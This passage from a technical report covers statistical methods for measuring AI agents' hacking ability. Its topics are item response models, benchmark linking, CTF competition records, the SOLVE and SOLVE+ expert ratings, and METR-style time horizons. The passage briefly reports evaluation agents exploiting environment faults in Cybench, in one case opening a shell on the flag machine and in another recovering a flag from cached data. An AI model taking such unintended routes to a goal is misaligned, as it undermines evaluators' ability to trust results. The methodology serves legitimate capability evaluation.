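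Such links are often based on far fewer systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the seven systems that link two versions of a benchmark from METR, an independent evaluator. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 21% larger in the new version than in the old, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Costa calculates that a link based on seven systems has an 80% chance of revealing a distortion only if it is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. He recommends choosing the common systems in advance, from different model families and across the whole range of earlier scores.

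### What happens when cells are missing

A connected matrix can still have many gaps, and these often follow a pattern, as when evaluators run only their strongest agents on the hardest ranges. In one of Kang's simulations, eight security products were tested against six types of attack, from port scans to operations by state-backed groups. A third of the combinations were missing, and some weak products were tested only against easy attacks. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, where 1 is a perfect match, while a two-parameter model recovered the order exactly.

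Kang then varied the share of missing cells and the spread of difficulties over 150 combinations. In the worst case, with 70% of cells missing and difficulties spread over 5 logits, averaged scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the true values. The two-parameter model's correlation never fell below 0.993. When cells were missing at random, the correlation for averaging stayed at 0.77 or above, so the main cause of its poor performance was the link between which agents were tested and how hard the targets were.

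The simulation favours the two-parameter model, because Kang used that model to generate the results. The scenarios had only 8 to 12 systems, but the three with missing cells had 200 to 1,000 trials for each tested pair of system and target, whereas a cyber range might get ten. Kang also required every system to attempt at least two targets and every target to have at least three systems. That rule does not guarantee a connected design, because two groups of three systems could satisfy it with two separate targets per group, and the groups would still be impossible to compare.

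### Targets that everyone solves or nobody solves

A target that no solver ever beats has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, for the same reason that an agent with a perfect record has no finite ability estimate. If every solver always beats the target, its difficulty estimate diverges toward negative infinity instead.

The failures do set a lower limit on how far the target's difficulty exceeds the agent's ability. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate is below 26% with 95% confidence, which puts the target at least 1.05 logits above the agent. A hundred failures out of a hundred raise this limit to 3.5 logits. There is no upper limit, because a target 10 logits above the agent and one 40 logits above it would both produce only failures. In a Bayesian fit, the prior largely determines how far beyond the lower limit the target is placed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and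 colleagues use hollow circles in their chart of task difficulties to mark tasks that every agent always solved or no agent ever solved, which at least lets readers discount those positions.

Targets that every agent solves, or that none solves, also don't help compare agents. If no agent solves ten of a benchmark's 40 targets and every agent solves another fifteen, only the remaining fifteen can distinguish one agent from another. As agents improve, they all come to solve the older anchor targets, which then no longer work as links. A related problem arises when some agents always solve a target and others never do, as AISI found when it compared three models on Zero Energy.

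### Why more runs on one target do not help

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent would do against networks in general has two sources of error. One is luck within each target, and more runs reduce it. The other is the choice of targets, and only more targets reduce that. If the evaluator uses m targets with n runs on each, then

(standard error)² = B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the variance between the agent's true success rates on different targets and W is the average variance between runs on the same target. Suppose that an agent's true success rate averages 50% over all targets of interest, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so B = 0.09 and W = 0.16.

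| Targets | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |

Ten runs spread over ten targets tell the evaluator more than a thousand runs on one.

*New Report*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, draws the same distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals, and some pairs of AI models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. AISI's range The Last Ones counts as one target in a claim about company networks in general, no matter how many steps it has or how many runs each agent gets.

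### Too few agents, and too many relatives

AI evaluators usually have many tasks and few AI models, and Jiang and colleagues tested how well the standard methods work in that situation. They took realistic task properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three common item response models. They then tried to recover the true values using marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. They ran 18,000 simulation conditions in total.

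The older methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve, for example because they fell into clusters. According to Bulut, the study found that 30 test takers were too few to estimate task properties well.

Published cyber matrices are smaller still. CWE-bench has eleven agents, the Stanford matrix for Cybench has eight, and AISI's study of multi-step attacks covered seven AI models on two ranges. The agents are also not independent samples, because successive versions from one developer resemble each other, as do two rows that differ only in token budget. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), 1,000 AI models from a public leaderboard fell into only 50 combinations of model family and size.

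Having few agents or few targets can also bias the estimates when joint maximum likelihood treats every ability and every difficulty as a separate unknown. Suppose two agents attempt many targets once each, and the stronger agent is truly 1 logit ahead. Targets that both or neither solve drop out of the fit. The stronger agent solves 73% of the rest, which corresponds to a gap of 1 logit. But the fit places the difficulty of each of these targets halfway between the two agents' abilities, so the predicted success rate depends on only half of the estimated gap. To match the 73%, the estimated gap must be 2 logits, twice the true value. Truong and Koyejo describe the same bias in the reverse case, with many test takers and few questions, and give remedies that also apply here. One is to treat the numerous unknowns, here the difficulties, as draws from a common distribution instead of estimating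 each separately.

Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted model to find out whether a particular matrix is large enough. The analyst treats the estimated abilities and difficulties as true, generates artificial results with the same gaps as the real matrix, refits the model and checks whether it recovers the original values. Bulut did this with 160 artificial leaderboards, each with roughly 27 or 54 agents. The estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, so 30 agents is not a universal threshold. But his model had only one parameter per task, and he had hundreds of tasks. The intervals for untested combinations of AI model and scaffold were also too narrow, containing the true ability 82% to 92% of the time instead of 95%.

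A quicker check is to leave out one agent at a time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates difficulties from 12 AI models and repeats the fit without each in turn. The average correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This shows that no single AI model dominates the estimates. But any two refits share ten of their eleven models, and the check would miss a weakness common to all 12 because it would affect every refit.

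### One hacking ability or several

The basic model gives each solver a single ability for web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). One agent in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) solved all three of its cryptography challenges, one of three in reverse engineering and neither of two in web security. This result alone doesn't rule out a single ability, because the cryptography challenges may have been easier. The model fails when solvers rank differently in different categories. That may have happened in this competition, where agents did worse than people in reverse engineering but four agents solved every cryptography challenge.

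Suppose agent A solves 80% of web targets and 20% of cryptography targets, and agent B does the reverse. On a test with eight web and two cryptography targets, A averages 68% and B 32%. If the proportions are swapped, B leads by the same margin. A single-ability fit would show a clear leader in both cases, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the estimated gap. Anchors can cause the same problem. If they are all cryptography challenges, they may badly misplace two groups of agents that otherwise attempted only web targets.

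A model with several abilities replaces aθ with a sum such as a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, so strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by face or voice. This sum suits a network with two separate ways in, but not one where the solver must exploit a website and then crack a key, because no amount of web skill will crack the key. *Position* describes another family of models that can represent either case by specifying whether a task needs all of certain skills or any one of them.

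Each extra ability to be estimated needs its own targets and links between groups. The agent above attempted 17 challenges in five categories, with two to five in each, which is far too few to estimate five abilities. With so little data, it is probably better to report each category separately and state that the intervals are wide.

### Targets that share parts

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all results, which assumes the results are independent given the abilities and difficulties. Targets that share code break this assumption. The 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are all in the same JavaScript engine, so an agent that knows how this engine manages memory has an advantage on many of them. In a cyber range, one set of stolen credentials may also open several machines.

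When targets share parts, the evidence looks stronger than it is. The forum post *Enough is enough* points out that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if ability is the only reason their results correlate, and it proposes a factor to reduce the apparent information. A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the results on m targets have a correlation of r beyond what ability explains, the effective number of targets is m / (1 + (m − 1)r). If r were 0.2 for the 41 vulnerabilities, they would carry about as much information as five unrelated targets.

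### What the ability number means

*Position* objects to treating θ, which exists only within a chosen statistical model, as a better-measured success rate. Two agents with equal accuracy can have different abilities if they fail on tasks with different discriminations. Suppose two targets both have difficulty 0, but one has discrimination a = 2 and the other a = 0.5. An agent that solves only the first gets a maximum-likelihood ability of 0.86 logits, and one that solves only the second gets −0.86, although both solved half the targets.

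When all agents attempt the same targets equally often, θ in the Rasch model is just accuracy on another scale. Truong and Koyejo prove that, if the model is correct, the number of successes then contains all the information about θ in the results. Letting discrimination vary need not change the ability estimates much either. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found a correlation of 0.995 between the abilities from the one-parameter and two-parameter models. When agents attempt different targets, accuracy is more misleading than θ, as in Kang's example of two systems with 73% accuracy.

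The reply does not establish that θ is a real property of an agent. Truong and Koyejo give three possible meanings for a statement such as "this model has an ability of 2.3 logits". The number could be the model's average score over many equivalent tests, a measure of an underlying capacity that causes its successes, or a summary of many skills that support each other without a common cause. Test results often cannot show which meaning is correct. *Position* does not reject item response theory for this reason, but it asks evaluators to state which meaning they intend and to check whether other statistical models lead to the same conclusion.

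When deciding on a release, an evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by converting θ back into a predicted success rate on a named list of targets, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can later check the prediction by running the agent on those targets. The prediction still depends on the estimated difficulty of each target, and if no agent has attempted a target, its difficulty has to be estimated from data outside the response matrix.

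## Where difficulty estimates for hacking tasks come from

Evaluators can estimate a target's difficulty from people's competition results, expert judgement, agents' results or a written description of the task. They can also time paid experts, which gives a difficulty in hours. Only fitting a model to solvers' results gives a difficulty directly in logits. Evaluators have to convert the other estimates to logits, using targets that have both kinds of estimate.

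### Competition records

Competition records are the easiest source of difficulty estimates for an old CTF challenge, because the organisers have already collected the data. Hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same challenges, and the platform logs each correct flag. Evaluators use these logs to find the solve count, which is the number of teams that solved the challenge, and the first-solve time, which is the time until the first team solved it.

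Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, used first-solve times to choose 40 challenges of widely varying difficulty. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They came from four competition organisers, who kept different records:

| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Source of the first-solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved every challenge |
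| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimates based on the organisers' chat messages |

One of the HKCert times is largely a guess. The organisers announced the first solves of the MOTP challenge 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. They had released the challenges in waves, but no record showed which wave included MOTP. Because the organisers had labelled it easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it was in the second wave, released four hours in, and entered 52 minutes. If MOTP was available from the start, the correct figure is 292 minutes. The estimate therefore depends on a subjective difficulty label, which first-solve times were supposed to replace.

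Even an exact first-solve time measures how long a challenge went unsolved, not how much work it took. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that teams choose which challenges to attempt and when, depending on the points available, their members' skills and their time zone. Team members also work in parallel. A challenge that was solved after six hours may have occupied three people the whole time, or one person for the last 20 minutes. Some of the time may also be computation, such as a program's search for a cryptographic key.

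A larger field also tends to produce a shorter first-solve time, because that time is the fastest among all the teams. If one team in a thousand can solve a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one team does so is 56% among Glacier's 831 teams and 99% among HackTheBox's 4,493. The HackTheBox estimates in Cybench may instead be too long, since a team outside the eight could have solved a challenge earlier.

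Solve counts don't depend on a single fast team, but they depend on how many people tried a challenge as well as how hard it was. In a survey of novices in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), 18 of 26 respondents said they had tried one challenge, while only 4 of 13 said they had tried another. If three of those four had solved it, the odds of success among people who tried would be 3 to 1. Counting the nine who didn't try as failures would reduce the odds to 3 to 10 and make the challenge look 2.3 logits harder.

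An item response model could correct for some of this. Teams that enter several competitions would make it possible to put the challenges on one scale, and wrong flags would show that a team had tried a challenge. Few, if any, such models seem to have been fitted to human CTF records. The closest work is by Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, who applied item response theory to the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory. That inventory tests what students on introductory courses understand, so its item difficulties can't be transferred to hacking challenges.

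Faults and cheating also affect competition records. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) notes that an unusually fast solve may reveal a flaw in the challenge's design or students passing flags to each other. When evaluators rebuild a challenge for AI agents, the old record no longer describes exactly the same target. In an early version of Cybench, an agent could open a command line directly on the machine that held the flag, and in another case an agent recovered a flag from leftover cached data. Zhang and colleagues found both faults by reading the run logs, and fixed them. The first-solve times could not have revealed either fault, because the human teams had competed on a different setup.

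How well first-solve time predicts difficulty for agents is still uncertain. In 2024, at least one agent solved 73% of the Cybench challenges with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none solved a challenge with a longer time unless it was given guidance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first-solve time was a strong indicator of difficulty. But these results only separate the easiest challenges from the rest, and don't show that a ten-hour challenge is harder for an agent than a one-hour challenge. Results from the best current agents can't show this either, because those agents solve practically all of Cybench, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

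### Competitions after the arrival of AI help

Another problem with recent competition records is that the human teams may be using AI. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of picoCTF, a large competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. The median first-solve time for hard challenges was between 40 and 340 minutes from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The average solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, and the top fifty teams all solved every challenge.

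Kearns and colleagues consider AI help the most plausible cause, although the platform can't detect which tools people use. They argue against leaked answers as the cause because the challenges were new and the fast solves began as soon as the competition opened. They also argue that the challenges had not become easier, but this relies on the organisers' view that the design was as complex as before. No challenges appeared in both years, so the records can't show whether the competitors were stronger or the challenges were easier. AI help is still the likelier explanation, because five of eight teams of AI agents had already solved 19 of 20 challenges at a Hack The Box event in April 2025.

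Evaluators who want to know how hard a task is for people without AI help can use older records, which are less likely to include such help, but published solutions to older challenges are more likely to be in an AI model's training data.

### Structured expert judgement

Challenge authors usually rate the difficulty of their own work, either with labels such as "easy" or with points. NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark of challenges from a university competition, uses author-assigned points from 1 to 500. Such ratings take little effort to produce, but different authors may apply different standards. Zhang and colleagues judged that a challenge with the highest rating in NYU CTF Bench was comparable to a Cybench challenge with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, far below Cybench's maximum of almost 25 hours.

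Irregular designed SOLVE to make ratings from different sources comparable. A judge who knows the intended solution answers a fixed set of questions, which yield four component scores from 0 to 10:

- Code analysis covers how readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
- Vulnerability discovery covers how complicated the flaws are, how many kinds there are, and whether they involve one function or several interacting programs.
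- Exploit development covers the complexity of the attack, the number of techniques it needs and the work of delivering it.
- Expert knowledge covers specialised subjects such as cryptography.

A formula called a smooth maximum combines the four component scores into an overall score close to the highest of them. A challenge with simple code but a very hard exploit therefore scores high, whereas an average would place it in the middle. The overall score runs from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve challenges that score below 4. Challenges that score from 4 to 6.9 require an experienced researcher, those from 7 to 8.9 an expert, and those at 9 or above the top skills in the field.

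The judge rates whole challenges rather than individual flaws, so Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, has no SOLVE score of its own. The same challenge can get a different score depending on whether it includes a hint or the server's source code.

To check the scores, Irregular rated 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the scores with three other measures using R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains. The scores had an R² of 0.79 with the challenge authors' difficulty labels, 0.83 with the logarithm of the solve count and 0.72 with the logarithm of the first-solve time. The solve count and first-solve time had an R² of 0.88 with each other, which Irregular treats as the upper limit for any rating.

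This is encouraging but limited evidence. With only 16 challenges, the 95% interval for the R² of 0.72 runs from about 0.37 to 0.90. Irregular chose challenges that span a wide range of difficulty, which makes a high R² easier to obtain than among challenges of similar difficulty. The judges may have known the results, because the organisers publish competition statistics and Irregular doesn't state whether its judges had seen them. Irregular also doesn't report how well the challenge authors' difficulty labels alone predicted the results, so the check doesn't establish that SOLVE is more accurate than those labels. Finally, Irregular has a commercial interest in a scale that makes its evaluations look rigorous.

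Irregular itself lists several weaknesses. Two experts may score the same challenge differently. A judge who did not write the challenge has to study it first, which limits how many targets anyone can rate. The version Irregular tested covers only challenges with available code, and some reverse-engineering challenges got odd scores because the judges had to skip the vulnerability stage. Challenges may also differ in how hard they are for AI models and for people, which may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol solved similar shares of the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber.

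To use SOLVE scores in an item response model, an evaluator can convert them to logits by fitting a line between score and estimated difficulty on targets that have both. The line then sets the prior for a new target. Suppose it predicts a difficulty of 2 logits with a standard deviation of 1, while the first runs alone give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 1. The two are equally precise, so the combined estimate is 1 logit, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The judge's score affects the estimate less as runs accumulate.

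### Ratings for whole operations

SOLVE covers vulnerability research (finding flaws) and exploit development (making use of them). An attacker in a network has to do more than that, so SOLVE+ adds reconnaissance (gathering information), operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (deceiving people), and planning. The evaluation's designers divide the operation into steps and score them before any AI system attempts it, and Irregular has a colleague review the scores.

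Within a step, the judge scores every capability except planning. If the five scores are c₁ to c₅, then

step score = ln(Σ e^cᵢ − 4)

A capability that a step doesn't need scores 0 and adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. Subtracting 4 removes these contributions when a step needs only one capability, so the step gets that capability's score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and a step with two capabilities at 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the steps, except that it subtracts one less than the number of steps instead of 4. The judge then adds a fifth of the planning score, which is at most 2 points.

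Irregular applied this to a ten-step operation that MITRE, a US research organisation, had modelled on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, so each step on its own fell in the Easy band. Combining the steps and adding 0.84 for planning gave 5.4, which is in the Medium band.

There is some mathematical support for this way of combining steps. In the sequential Rasch model, the odds against finishing are

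Π(1 + e^(bᵢ − θ)) − 1

where bᵢ is the difficulty of step i. If the agent rarely fails, this is close to Σ e^(bᵢ − θ). The log-odds of finishing are then about θ − ln Σ e^bᵢ, as if the range were a single target with difficulty ln Σ e^bᵢ. The approximation is poor for agents that often fail. With 32 equally hard steps and a 95% chance at each, it predicts that the agent finishes in 37% of runs, but the true figure is 19%.

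The argument also requires one SOLVE+ point to equal one logit, which nobody appears to have tested. Irregular calls the 2-point limit for planning its current best estimate, and it illustrates SOLVE+ with a worked example instead of comparing scores with solvers' results. The breakdown by step is therefore probably more useful than the total, because evaluators can compare the steps Irregular expected to be hard with the steps where agents get stuck.

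### Agents' own results

A joint fit to agents' runs needs no human competition or judge, but many of the runs reveal little. In the two-parameter model, the information that one run gives about an agent's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

where a is the target's discrimination and P is the agent's chance of success. If a = 1, a target that the agent solves half the time gives 0.25 per run, and one that it solves 95% of the time gives 0.05. The evaluator would need about five runs at the easier target to learn as much as from one at the harder.

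Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, use this formula to decide which tasks to run next. Their tasks are defensive, like those of CWE-bench, and hidden tests grade the agent's repairs. The procedure is a loop:

1. A varied set of agents attempts a first batch of 150 tasks.
2. A Bayesian two-parameter model estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties and discriminations.
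3. At each ability level, the system divides the share of agents near that level by the information that the existing tasks provide there.
4. The level with the highest result becomes the difficulty to aim for. The system picks suitable tasks from the pool or has a group of AI agents build new ones.
5. Agents attempt the new tasks, and the loop repeats until the largest gap in information is small enough.

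Luo and colleagues ran nine AI models, each in two scaffolds, on the final pool of 353 tasks. Their method, SecProbe, needed 244 tasks to reduce the largest information gap to 30% of its initial size. Building tasks at random took 328, and planning them all at once took 346, so SecProbe needed 29.5% fewer tasks than planning them all at once. This comparison favours SecProbe because it chooses tasks to reduce that gap. A fairer test used three AI models that had played no part in building or calibrating the tasks. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to bring the error in estimated ability below a set limit, 23% fewer than the 181 needed with random selection. The error was measured against the estimates from all 353 tasks, not against a known true ability.

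Building a task cost about $0.64, but running all 18 agents once on every task cost an estimated $5,000. Runs therefore account for almost all of the cost of calibration. That cost would be higher for a large cyber range, where a single run can use tens of millions of tokens.

The builders could control difficulty on average, but not reliably for a single task. Luo and colleagues requested easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on each version. It passed 44% of its runs on the easy versions, 27% on the medium and 13% on the hard, but only 22 of the 30 sets came out in the requested order. Chance explains some of the errors, since five runs are too few to rank versions of similar difficulty.

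Grading errors also distort difficulty estimates. When experts examined 100 repairs that had passed the tests, they judged eight incomplete. Counting incomplete repairs as successes makes a task look easier than it is, while rejecting correct repairs makes it look harder. Fitting the model doesn't reveal either error, because it uses only the recorded passes and failures.

### Predictions from the task description

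Some evaluators want a difficulty estimate before paying for any runs. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tests a method for this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including Cybench. A language model reads each task and writes out its reasoning about how to solve it. The method then runs smaller models over this text and records how uncertain they are about each next token. A regression combines this uncertainty with features such as the text's length and content to predict the difficulty that an earlier Rasch fit assigned to the task.

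The predictions were much better than chance but too weak to replace runs. Their rank correlation with the fitted difficulties was 0.40 when the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 on benchmarks outside its training data. Description length alone gave correlations of about 0.09 and 0.10. In a version of the analysis with slightly higher correlations, the method ordered about 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

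Correlation is a stricter test here than AUC, which Ge and colleagues used to evaluate their predictions about coding agents. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones on any set of tasks. A high AUC can therefore come from good ability estimates alone.

For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the paper estimates that the method would use 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten runs per task. But the method can only learn to predict the fitted difficulties, which include any effect of infeasible tasks or strict grading. A regression trained on a benchmark with many impossible tasks could learn to associate signs of a broken task with high difficulty.

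The paper also compares predicted with observed difficulty to find such problems. It gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already criticised in an audit. A task whose instructions left out necessary information was much harder than predicted, and one that AI models had probably seen in training was easier than predicted. These two examples illustrate the method but don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

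### Ranges with no planted route

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for a range such as Zero Energy, where the designers planted no way in. Irregular excludes from SOLVE any challenge that requires a flaw the judge doesn't know about, because the judge can't rate how hard it is to find. SOLVE+ has the same problem because the attack must first be divided into steps. A description of the network gives a text-based predictor no route to assess, and there is usually no competition record, so the estimate has to come from solvers' results.

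If the solvers' abilities are known from other targets, their results on a range can be used to estimate its difficulty on the same scale. Suppose three agents have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 logits and reach the goal in 0, 3 and 8 of their ten runs. The maximum-likelihood difficulty is 2.6 logits, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.4. This calculation assumes that the abilities are exact and that they carry over to this kind of range. The second assumption is doubtful if the ability estimates come from short CTF puzzles, which don't test whether an agent can find its way through a large network.

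Once an agent gets into a network, experts can study its route and rate the steps with SOLVE+. But the rating applies only to that route, and another agent may find an easier one. The experts also already know where the flaw is, so they may underestimate how hard it was to find. They also have to check whether the route relied on an environment fault before they treat its difficulty as a property of the network.

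### Choosing between the sources

A judge who rates a system's intended design will miss any fault they don't know about. Results on the system as built include the fault's effect, but don't identify it. Both kinds of estimate are therefore useful for an important target. A large disagreement between them is a reason to inspect the system, although it may also mean that the judge was wrong.

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Sensitivity to environment faults |
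|---|---|---|---|
| Competition records | Low for past challenges, high for new ones | Teams' choices, size and strength of the field, AI help | Include faults in the competition's version, but not faults that evaluators add when they rebuild it |
| SOLVE and SOLVE+ | Expert time to study each target | Judges' subjectivity, and a scale based on human skill | Miss faults unknown to the judge |
| Agents' results | High, since every estimate needs runs | Few agents, many of them closely related | Include every fault that affects the runs, but count it as part of the difficulty |
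| Prediction from the description | Low, about 4 million tokens per 100 tasks | Weak ordering, especially on new benchmarks | Misses faults that leave no trace in the description |

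## Expressing difficulty in human expert time

An official learns very little from reading that an agent has an ability of 2.3 logits, because the analyst chose the scale's zero point. Even a gain of one logit is hard to interpret. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. Each step is one logit, but the steps don't necessarily add equal amounts of mathematical ability.

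Peters, who wrote the 2025 analysis of offensive tasks mentioned earlier, argues that the main advantage of expressing difficulty in human working time is that it is easy to understand. A policymaker can understand that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human expert six minutes, and can then ask when agents will complete hour-long ones. Evaluators can use human time as the measure of difficulty from the start, or they can estimate difficulty from agents' results and convert it to time afterwards.

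### Human time in place of difficulty

METR developed the best-known version of the direct method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted this formula to the agents' results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time people take on the task, while h and β are estimated separately for each agent. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

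The formula also says that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1. On a task that takes people 15 minutes, its odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds at a rate p gives

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1. The example agent's 95% horizon would be about three minutes, but Kwa and colleagues considered their dataset too small to measure horizons at such high success rates.

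The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time people took to do the same tasks. The agent itself may finish in five minutes or run all night.

The 170 tasks took people between one second and 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. They ran each agent about eight times per task. Because agents tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together, they weighted each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3 from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

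### What a joint fit does differently

METR's formula looks like the Rasch model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. But a joint fit estimates difficulty from the solvers' results, whereas METR fixes it from human times before any agent runs. An agent's horizon therefore doesn't change when someone adds other agents to the dataset, and two agents can be compared even if they attempted different targets, because the human times place those targets on one scale.

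A drawback is that agents' results can't correct a misleading human time. Suppose agents find some ten-minute tasks very hard and some two-hour tasks very easy. A joint fit would raise the difficulty estimates for the first group and lower them for the second. METR's formula can only flatten the agent's curve, which lowers β and widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A short 80% horizon may therefore mean that the agent is unreliable, or that human time is a poor guide to what the agent finds hard.

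Since each agent has its own β, the ranking of two agents can also depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, while one with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 22 minutes.

Fixing difficulty in advance also changes the effect of an environment fault. If a fault makes a target easier for agents, a joint fit can lower the target's estimated difficulty, provided that enough agents benefit. When difficulty is fixed, the extra successes only raise the estimate of the agent's horizon. METR has some protection against the opposite fault, one that makes a task impossible, because people completed every task at least once.

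*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It combined item response theory with a spline, a flexible curve, to analyze METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates also predicted held-out results better.

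One possible reason for the flat stretch is how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time is weak evidence of how hard the task itself is.

### Estimating difficulty first and converting it to time

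BRIDGE, a method published in February 2026, starts from a joint fit. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered pass-or-fail results on METR's timed tasks, Cybench, a coding benchmark, a machine-learning benchmark and a set of professional office tasks. About half the cells in the combined matrix had a result.
2. They fitted a two-parameter model to this matrix.
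3. On METR's tasks, where they knew the human time, t, they fitted the line ln t = m + kb, where b is the task's estimated difficulty.
4. They used the same line to predict human times for tasks that nobody had timed.

The line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of b multiplied human time by 2.26, so k is about 0.82. A task that is two units harder should take a person about five times as long. An AI model's ability converts to a 50% horizon the same way.

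An R² of 0.81 allows large errors on single tasks because the human times for METR's tasks range so widely. If the natural logarithms of those times have a standard deviation of 3, which would be plausible for tasks from one second to 30 hours, the typical error around the line is a factor of 3.7.

Liu and colleagues tested BRIDGE on Cybench's hacking tasks by comparing its predictions with first-solve times. The R² was 0.45, and 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. These figures can both be correct only if most of the recorded times were fairly similar, a few predictions were very wrong, or the R² was calculated on minutes rather than their logarithms. BRIDGE did better than two simpler approaches. Difficulties based on plain success rates greatly underestimated the times, while two language models that estimated times from the task descriptions ranked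 the tasks roughly correctly but overestimated the times.

Close agreement would not prove the predicted times are right, either. The line converts difficulty to the time a METR contractor would need working alone, while a first-solve time is the fastest team's time in a competition. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every challenge no AI model solved, so BRIDGE gives no estimates for the hardest ones.

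The link between the timed tasks and Cybench is also weak. According to the list of models, nine have Cybench results, and only one of them, GPT-4o, also attempted METR's tasks. The others are connected to METR's tasks through the coding benchmark. If newer models have improved faster at hacking than at coding, the fit will underestimate both the difficulty of the Cybench challenges and their human times. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of the results at random, the estimated difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. But the gaps in the real matrix are not random, because mostly older models attempted the timed tasks and mostly newer ones attempted Cybench.

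BRIDGE put the best models of late 2025 at a 50% horizon of about two hours, doubling roughly every six months. Liu and colleagues present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's human times to convert abilities into hours. Their 80% horizon was about a third of the 50% one, a smaller drop than METR's. This may be partly because they counted a METR task as solved if a model succeeded in at least half of its runs, which makes an unreliable model look reliable.

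### Time horizons for hacking

Three studies have measured horizons on offensive tasks, all with versions of METR's method.

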